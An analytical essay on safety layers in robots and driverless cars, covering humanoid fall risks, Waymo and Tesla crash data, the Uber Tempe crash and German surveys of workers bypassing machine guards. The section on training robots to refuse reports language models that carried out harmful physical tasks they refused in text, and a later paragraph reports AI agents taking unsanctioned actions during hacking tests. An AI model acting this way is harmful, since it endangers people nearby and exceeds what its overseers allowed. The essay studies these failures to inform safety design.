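For robots, the usual complaint is that engineers size protective fields for the worst case. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) argues for a "virtual cell" whose boundaries expand and contract as the robot and the people around it move. Sharif is a founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He also wants manufacturers to be able to combine different kinds of cheap sensors and test them as a whole, instead of buying expensive safety-rated parts. He would make the safety layer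 more flexible but not remove it, since he still wants a "deterministic safety kernel" that behaves predictably when the AI's perception fails.

### When two controllers disagree

In December 2025, the owner of a new Tesla Model Y complained to NHTSA that the car had stopped suddenly on a residential street at night. Full Self-Driving was in control when the automatic emergency braking came on, although the owner could see no hazard. Nothing hit the car, but the owner described a whiplash effect on the people inside. The complaint, reproduced in VIN Decoder's *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (2025), is one person's account. If it is accurate, the emergency braking overrode the driving software, which had treated the road as clear.

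A conflict can do more harm when both controllers have noticed a real obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 12 m ahead, and the tyres have enough grip to accelerate the car at 8 m/s² in any direction. Ignoring reaction times:

- If the main controller swerves, the car moves 2 m sideways in about 0.7 seconds. It travels 10.6 m forward in that time and misses the obstacle.
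- If the safety layer orders full braking, the car needs 14 m to stop. The brakes use all the grip, so the car cannot swerve, and it hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s.

Here the safety layer causes a crash that the main controller would have avoided. But if the main controller had not detected the obstacle, the car would have hit it at the full 15 m/s. Braking removes 85% of the energy from that crash. Which case matters more depends on how often the main controller fails to detect an obstacle and how often it is about to steer safely around one.

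A better layer would check whether the swerve is safe before blocking it, but it would need to detect whether the next lane is clear. Letting the main controller mark its own swerve as safe would be simpler, but Koopman and his colleagues warn against that override.

Tesla dealt with a similar conflict between sensors by removing one of them. Its cars used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, and Safe Self Drive reports that Elon Musk gave disagreements between the two as a reason for dropping radar. Reports of false braking later fell, but The Brake Report notes that the fall also coincided with software updates in February and March 2022, so it is unclear how much the removal contributed. The removal also left the cars without radar to catch the cameras' mistakes.

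Nvidia wants to keep both the robot's own computer and the sensors around the workplace, and have them share more information. According to Business Report's summary of a Bloomberg story, Nvidia's safety framework for humanoids, Halos, combines the two so that if one system is wrong about a situation, another can override it. This is a vendor's description of a product, and it does not cover what happens when the overriding system is the one that is wrong.

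### When stopping is the danger

A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, and some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg). "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal. Manufacturers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few humanoids have worked near people yet.

If a robot 1.7 m tall topples stiffly, like a pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Anyone within 1.7 m of its feet could be underneath it. A factory robot's ordinary emergency stop would therefore be a poor choice for this machine when someone is standing next to it.

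Manufacturers now offer several alternatives:

- Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid, 4NE1, first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it cannot, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", in Mint's paraphrase of the founder, David Reger.
- Agility Robotics says that its Digit 5 watches for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down when someone comes near. In Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, the company's promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.
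- Dexmate avoids the problem by replacing the legs with a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the low centre of mass means the robot "will not fall".

All of these are vendors' claims, and none includes a failure rate. To sit or kneel safely, the robot needs power, working joints and balancing software, and it has to start early enough. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to react and one second to kneel, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. To be on its knees before the person comes within 1.7 m, it has to detect them at about 3.5 m. Kneeling is a sensible response to someone approaching, but it doesn't help after a sudden loss of power. An inward collapse might still work then, if the joints fold the right way without any control, but Reger's description does not establish that they do.

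Dexmate's solution is the easiest to check, because an engineer can measure the robot's centre of mass and the width of its base. It makes an ordinary stop safe again, but the resulting robot cannot climb stairs. Even with a low centre of mass, it can still fall, especially if a long arm is holding something heavy.

Stopping a robot mid-task may be dangerous even if the robot cannot fall over. An arm might be holding a heavy part above someone or pouring a hot liquid. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes deciding in advance how the robot should leave each stage of a task. At random moments, engineers would then withdraw the robot's permission to continue and compare its response with the approved plan. They would also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

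A second layer can carry out such a plan. For the arm above someone's head, it could hold the part still under power instead of releasing it, or move it aside first. The danger of stopping is therefore a reason to change the safe state rather than remove the layer. The objection is stronger for humanoids, which still lack a certified fallback. Until they have one, unless the site keeps people out of reach, a manufacturer may have to choose between a layer that could make the robot fall and one that relies on the robot's own balancing software.

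### Taking the person out of the car

Early driverless taxis carried a safety driver or monitor, a person who could intervene if the software made a mistake. This person is also a second safety layer, though an unreliable one. If they need 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and react, a car moving at 15 m/s travels more than 22 m before they intervene.

Waymo provides by far the most data on driving without a human driver. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way through June 2026, according to its published safety data. The company compares their crashes with estimates for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

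| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. The figures count every crash of each type, whoever was at fault. Rear-end crashes fell less than most, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169. A car that often braked for nothing would probably be in more of these crashes than a human driver, so the figure suggests that Waymo has kept the danger from false trips fairly low.

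*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of an earlier period, had similar results. It covers 56.7 million miles and uses police reports and state mileage data to calculate the human crash rates. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

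Waymo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark based on a national estimate that 32% go unreported, though the true share may vary by city. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The analysts also adjust for where in each city the cars drive, but exclude freeways from the benchmark.

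Waymo compares its cars with human drivers rather than with the same cars carrying a safety driver, which is a more important limitation for the case against safety layers. The figures show that a car with no one at the wheel can be safer than an average driver, but not whether a safety driver would have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused others by intervening badly.

Some failures may not show up in crash figures. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into many reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo had filed a recall in December 2025. An attentive safety driver could have stopped for the bus, but a layer that detects only obstacles in the car's path would not have braked until a child stepped out.

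Waymo has also removed only the human layer. It has said its cars have a second computer that can stop the vehicle if the main one fails, and backup steering, braking and power. Because its record comes from machines that keep automatic protection, it provides little evidence about a machine with none.

Tesla began withdrawing its human monitors more recently. When its robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025, each car had a monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in a few cars while keeping monitors in the rest of the fleet. Observers saw other cars following the ones without monitors. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported claims that the monitors had moved into these chase cars,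 but Tesla had not confirmed this. If so, Tesla moved the human layer farther away before removing it.

By August, Tesla's whole Austin robotaxi fleet appeared to be running without monitors on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The evidence came from an independent website that tracks the cars (IT之家, 2026, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*). In September, Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

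A million miles is too few to judge the service by serious crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's table, an average driver would be in about 0.2 such crashes over that distance, so a record with none would prove little. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one. Data from the months when cars with and without monitors ran at the same time could be more informative. If Tesla published those data and the two groups drove similar routes, they would allow the comparison that Waymo's figures lack.

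The company has since made the removal harder to reverse. Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November 2026. Teslarati, an outlet friendly to Tesla, describes the car in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) as relying entirely on the company's driving software. That is a journalist's wording, and it does not establish whether the car has an independent braking function or a backup computer. Those details matter more to the case for a second layer than the missing steering wheel does.

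### Training the robot to refuse

If developers could train a robot's main model to recognise danger and stop by itself, a separate layer might seem unnecessary. The most prominent recent attempt is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, which plans a robot's tasks and passes instructions to other software that moves the joints. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report the developer's own results: the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby, resumes only when the area is clear, and outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduces another of the developer's tests, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help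 when it is unsure.

Training can cover hazards that a simple safety layer cannot. A laser scanner can detect a person's leg, but not that a robot is about to mix bleach with ammonia. To prevent that, some part of the robot has to read the labels and identify the mixture as dangerous.

A model that refuses a harmful request in text may still carry it out when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading general-purpose models the same five harmful tasks, first as text requests and then with the models controlling a two-armed robot. The tasks were to stab a doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a lithium power bank into water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the ordinary text requests, but only 19% when they controlled the grippers of a simulated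 robot.

On the physical robot, the six models tested refused 18% of 612 trials with the same kind of control. The three models that also commanded the joints directly refused more often, in 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request but refused nothing on the real robot. In simulation, the models never refused the burner, toaster or power bank tasks, even when told what the objects were.

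Some failures came from perception. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as human-shaped, and both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol described the doll as things like "a bag of pink food". In other trials, the model had the information but did not use it. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials with gripper control, and went ahead in 18 of those 21.

The perception failures are examples of common-cause failure. When the same model chooses the action and decides whether to refuse it, one misidentified object can lead it to choose a harmful action and then fail to refuse it. A separate scanner would not have recognised the doll either, but a limit on force or speed around anything in the workspace would have applied whether or not the doll was recognised.

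The study is limited because it used a single wording for each task and had another AI model judge the simulated trials. It also did not test Gemini Robotics ER 2, whose training might carry over better. Models also do better with obvious dangers. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), which ran 20 trials of each task, four of six models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Even there, the researchers added a guard that kept every command within the arms' operating limits.

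Another option is to add a reviewer that checks each proposed action. *LEASH* (2026) tests one, and 25 to 33 unsafe actions still got through with GPT-6 Luna as the planner, compared with 13 with Gemini 4 Argon. The protection therefore depended partly on the model being checked. A fixed limit on speed or force would avoid that dependence.

Google DeepMind does not present training as a replacement for other protection. Parada describes combining AI safety measures with traditional physical ones. An earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, could trigger separate onboard safety systems, such as collision avoidance, according to The Robot Report. The company wrote in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this version's ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

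In the model card for the newer *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A manufacturer would be using the model for safety-critical work if it removed a warehouse robot's protective field because the model had learned to stop for people.

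## Whether behaviour becomes less predictable when a layer is switched off

Switching off a safety layer can make a machine more predictable in one sense and less predictable in another. It may run more smoothly in ordinary use, with fewer sudden stops or swerves, but in a rare emergency its behaviour may no longer stay within limits someone could have stated beforehand. For example, a warehouse robot without its protective field no longer halts for a scrap of plastic film, but whether it stops for a person then depends on its main controller.

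Uber made this trade with a fleet of experimental cars. On 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

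The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, a laser scanner, radars and cameras. An employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. At 9:58 p.m. the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk.

Uber's software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, but it could predict such a path from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

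| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
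| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification it discarded the record of her earlier movement. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

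### One second without braking

The car still did not brake hard, because Uber had restricted its emergency braking. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, sets out the rule. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then took these steps:

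1. For one second it held back its planned braking, a step called "action suppression". It used the time to check whether the hazard was real and to look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. It gave the operator no alert at this point.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within both limits could avoid a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not avoid a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

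Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has a stationary obstacle 28 m ahead. To avoid it, the car must brake at 20² ÷ (2 × 28) = 7.1 m/s², slightly over the limit, so the software waits. One second later the obstacle is 8 m away and the car would need to brake at 25 m/s², far beyond what its tyres can do. If the obstacle stayed in the car's path, the rule could therefore delay braking until the car could no longer avoid the crash, and then prevent hard braking for that reason.

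In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded its alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* records that the self-driving system was operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. Anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that the car would not brake hard in this situation, but the rule put no useful limit on how fast the car might hit someone.

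Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. According to the preliminary report, which KQED quoted at the time, Uber restricted emergency braking to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber had some reason to worry. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Those totals do not show how often the test car had braked unnecessarily, and drivers also run into cars stopped at red lights.

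### The Volvo systems that Uber switched off

Volvo had built the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which used a radar and a camera and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems were nearly an independent safety layer, since they did not rely on Uber's sensors or classifications. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

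Some coverage, including Fortune (2018), reported that Uber also disabled Volvo's braking to reduce erratic behaviour. The NTSB's later reports give two different reasons, on which Uber and Volvo agreed. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to decide which command to follow if both systems ordered braking. Uber therefore restricted its own system's braking to make the car smoother, but disabled Volvo's because the two systems conflicted.

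Uber switched off Volvo's system, which would brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and Uber's own system did not brake for this purpose. The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing their capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Volvo, which took part in the investigation, simulated how its systems would have responded in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the video of the crash. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

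These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The pedestrian function worked only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph. An impact below 10 mph would also require the brakes to cut the car's speed by more than 33 mph, but the NTSB gives 28 mph as the system's maximum reduction for a pedestrian.

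Other tests still support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In European New Car Assessment Programme tests, a different Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing its path at up to 37 mph.

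### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

Even without Volvo's system, the car had some time to brake after Uber's software recognised the emergency. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² at once, its speed on reaching that point would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 18 mph. An impact at 18 mph has nearly four-fifths less energy than one at 39 mph.

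However, the limit on how quickly braking could build up makes this result unrealistic for Uber's software. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car would have reached Herzberg in about 1.2 seconds. It would have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 31 mph if we include that it was already slowing gently for a planned right turn. Ending action suppression would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also allowed the braking to build up faster.

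| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | About 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | The car stops about 1 m short |

The 20 m/s³ in the table is the limit Uber adopted after the crash, and 9 m/s² is roughly the deceleration police found the car could achieve on that road. The last two rows are idealised, because real brakes cannot reach full force instantly.

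The table also leaves out Herzberg's movement. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would have reached the point of impact about 0.4 seconds later than it did. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved almost 0.6 m farther in that time. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side of the car, the side she was walking towards, so the extra distance might have reduced the impact to a glancing blow.

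Another rule besides action suppression limited braking. If Uber had removed only the one-second wait, the software would still have calculated that the crash was unavoidable and slowed the car only gradually, but the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier.

### The operator

With Volvo's systems off and Uber's own braking restricted, the car depended mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On this trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from the video service show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

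According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The agency attributes the operator's distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Improving the main controller can therefore make its human supervisor worse at noticing when it fails.

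Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. This removed a second observer, who might also have objected to the driver using a phone. The driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

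Cameras inside the cars could have partly replaced that colleague, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Each of these decisions made the operator's attention more important. Uber could suppress braking and do without Volvo's system because the operator was supposed to brake. Assuming her glances on this trip were unrelated to the traffic, an emergency at a random moment had about a one in three chance of occurring while she was looking down. Her distraction was a common cause of failure for every protection that relied on her.

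### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes, among others:

- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority.
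- The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

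The two technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's layer therefore took at most nine months to solve. This weakens the argument that Uber had to choose between its own software and an independent layer, although Uber might not have known in advance how long the work would take.

Uber also reported that hard braking for false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. If so, it had restored a limit on the car's behaviour without making the car less smooth. But this is the company's own account and covers only speeds up to 25 mph, and the software had improved in other ways over the same period. At 45 mph, a car has to react to objects farther away, where its sensors collect less data.

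When Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, the program classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her. By Uber's account, a better main controller alone would have prevented this crash. But Uber's engineers already knew what had happened when they ran the simulation, and an independent layer is meant to cover failures that nobody has discovered yet.

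### Who was blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency traced to a poor safety culture
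- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB included the decision to switch off Volvo's systems in its findings but did not name it in its statement of probable cause. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, put more weight on the design of the test programme. In a separate statement, he called the event "a crash that was predictable and avoidable" and wrote that only its exact time and place had been unforeseeable.

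The NTSB does not decide legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only party convicted, although Uber had relied on her to make up for the missing protection.

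### How much one crash can prove

The car's records from the Tempe crash show in unusual detail how the protection failed, including when the car detected Herzberg, recognised the emergency and held back its braking. Together with tests of Volvo's system, they strongly suggest that the missing layer would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Comparing the Therac-25 with its predecessor supports a similar inference about hardware interlocks.

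We can infer much less from the crash about how often a missing layer causes harm. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full lap. At the rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, average drivers would have had about an 11% chance of at least one serious crash over that distance. One death is therefore weak evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones, especially because investigators looked closely at this route only after someone had died there.

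Crash investigations also leave out the harm a safety layer might have caused. Volvo's simulation tested how its system would have responded to Herzberg, but not how often it would have braked unnecessarily on the other laps, or whether a following car would have hit the braking car as a result.

In a similar case involving software, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on hacking tasks in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The exercise compared two test environments, and AISI reported no runs with the filters on, so the results cannot show how much of this behaviour the filters would have prevented.

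To measure a layer's effect, a developer has to put the same machine through the same situations with the layer on and off. On public roads, a safer method is to leave the layer running but disconnect it from the brakes, and record each time it would have intervened. Once Uber had solved the radar interference, it could have collected this record for Volvo's system on every lap. Engineers could then have compared the needless stops the system would have made with the hazards Uber's software had missed.

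## Whether safety layers stay in place once machines are in use

Uber decided as a company to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, and investigators could reconstruct why. In a factory, the person who disables a safety layer is often an operator trying to clear a jam, and usually nobody records it. German accident insurers have twice estimated how common this is, but the results are rough because both estimates relied on people's opinions rather than inspections of a sample of machines.

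### Two German surveys

HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published the first study. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes a general questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts and a detailed one covering about 200 machines. On average, respondents to the general questionnaire put the share of protective devices that people bypass permanently at 14% and the share they bypass at times at 23%, according to *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006). Later publications often quote the sum, 37%.

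The figure of "about 1,000 experts" is too high. The full report, now published by HVBG's successor DGUV, is based on 940 completed forms, about 65% of them from inspectors or safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

DGUV's research institute, IFA, ran the second survey between late 2019 and summer 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the results.

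| | 2006 study | 2019–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What people estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Bypassed permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Bypassed at times | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The 37% and 27.2% figures measure different things, so the fall from one to the other does not by itself show progress. The 37% is a share of protective devices, but HVBG's own press release, on the website of DGUV, applied it to machines. If every machine had three protective devices and people bypassed 37% of all devices at random, 75% of machines would have at least one bypassed device. That share would be only 37% if people always bypassed all three devices on the same machines.

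The second study's estimate from wood and metal companies, that 39.6% of machines had bypassed devices, is the closest match to the first study. With three devices per machine, between 13% and 40% of devices could be bypassed. The share of bypassed devices could therefore have fallen by nearly two-thirds since 2006, or risen slightly. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that bypassing had become less common over the past decade, while 18.5% believed it had become more common.

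The estimates could also be too high or too low. In more than 90% of the cases that inspectors examined for the first study, someone could have quickly undone the bypass, for example before a safety officer's visit. If people did this, experts' estimates would be too low. But IFA recruited its respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and people who have seen a lot of bypassing may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

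The harm from bypassing is just as hard to count. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks, puts injuries from bypassing at about 10,000 a year. According to the 2006 report, the insurers' accident statistics did not record bypassing as a cause, so such totals are probably estimates too. In IFA's survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing at a company they worked for or supervised.

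### Why people bypass a layer

The detailed questionnaire from the first study is more useful for understanding why people bypass protection, because it includes the operators' own reasons. Inspectors filled it in for 202 bypasses that they had found or staff had pointed out. They did not fill it in for machines whose protection was intact, so it cannot show how common bypassing is.

People mostly bypass a protective device because it gets in the way of a particular job. In IFA's survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault clearing as one of the tasks where bypassing is most common, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting, and 51.1% named repairs. Workers doing these jobs often have to watch the machine move up close, but an interlock stops it as soon as the guard opens. Respondents in the 202 cases rated the restricted view as the worst drawback of the protective devices, at 2.6 on a scale from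 1 to 4. Slower work and interruptions scored about 2.

Time pressure is another reason people bypass safety devices. When the general questionnaire asked for reasons in people's own words, 43% of the answers concerned saving time or producing more. Where someone had bypassed a device for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job. More than half of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment does not explain this. About half carried a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements.

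Bypasses also tend to stay in place after the job is done. When someone had bypassed a safety device for a special task, it stayed bypassed in 69% of cases after the machine returned to automatic running. If a worker bypasses a device for a ten-minute adjustment and leaves it bypassed for an eight-hour shift, the machine runs unprotected for 48 times as long as the job required. The next person to use the machine may not know about the bypass, and about 5% of the operators were unaware that they were working on a bypassed machine.

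Those who did know were seldom worried. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger from the bypass at 4.23 on average and operators at 2.53. According to the report, operators judge by experience, and usually nothing happens. If a bypassed machine injures someone once in 20 years on average, its operator has a 95% chance of seeing no injury in any one year.

Managers often go along with it. They tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of the 202 cases, and in about 14% operators said that their employer expected it. In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass. DGUV compared companies where managers tolerated bypassing with those where they did not:

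| | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanent bypass | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident from bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on whether people bypass safeguards. That is plausible, but one person supplied all the answers about each company. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because the more often people bypass safeguards, the more likely a manager is to find out, for example after an accident.

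The type of device makes a large difference to how often people bypass it. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people bypass movable guards, such as interlocked gates, frequently or permanently. Only 14.9% said this of light curtains, pressure mats and similar devices, which DGUV says is because they hinder work less. This is mildly encouraging for mobile robots, whose laser scanners work much like light curtains. But the 2006 study covered only stationary machines, and a scanner also hinders work if it stops the robot for every passer-by.

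### Scoring the incentive

IFA turned these findings into a method for predicting where people will want to bypass a device. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) sets it out, and the ISO standard on interlocks now includes it. Someone who knows the machine takes one protective device at a time and asks three questions about every task:

1. Does the manufacturer allow the task in the operating mode that people use for it?
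2. Can they do the task without bypassing the device?
3. What advantages would they have if the device were not there? Each possible advantage, such as faster work or a better view, scores 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear.

The incentive is *high* if the answer to question 1 or 2 is "no". Otherwise, it is *present* if there is at least one + or ++, and *low* if there are only zeros. The whole device gets the score of its worst task. IFA forbids averaging because a bypass made for a rare task may become permanent.

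Take an invented example, a fenced cell in which a robot arm grinds metal castings. The device is the interlock on the gate.

| Task | Allowed and possible without a bypass? | Advantage of a bypass | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Yes | 0 | Low |
| Clearing a jammed casting | Yes, but the stop and restart take four minutes | ++ (faster) | Present |
| Checking the first casting of a batch | Yes, but solid panels hide the grinding wheel | + (better view) | Present |
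| Teaching the arm a new path | No, because the arm has to move while a worker stands next to it | Not scored | High |
| Cleaning | Yes | 0 | Low |

The gate's overall score is high because of one task that may come up only once a month. DGUV's *A new app* (2018), which describes a tablet version of the method, states that such a machine is not safe, and this holds even if the interlock works perfectly.

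The jams are the more frequent temptation to use a bypass. If the cell jams ten times a shift and a bypass cuts each interruption from four minutes to one, the operator saves half an hour per shift. Bypasses in the 2006 study took about 12 minutes on average to set up, so one that took that long would make up for that time after four jams.

A designer can remove each incentive separately:

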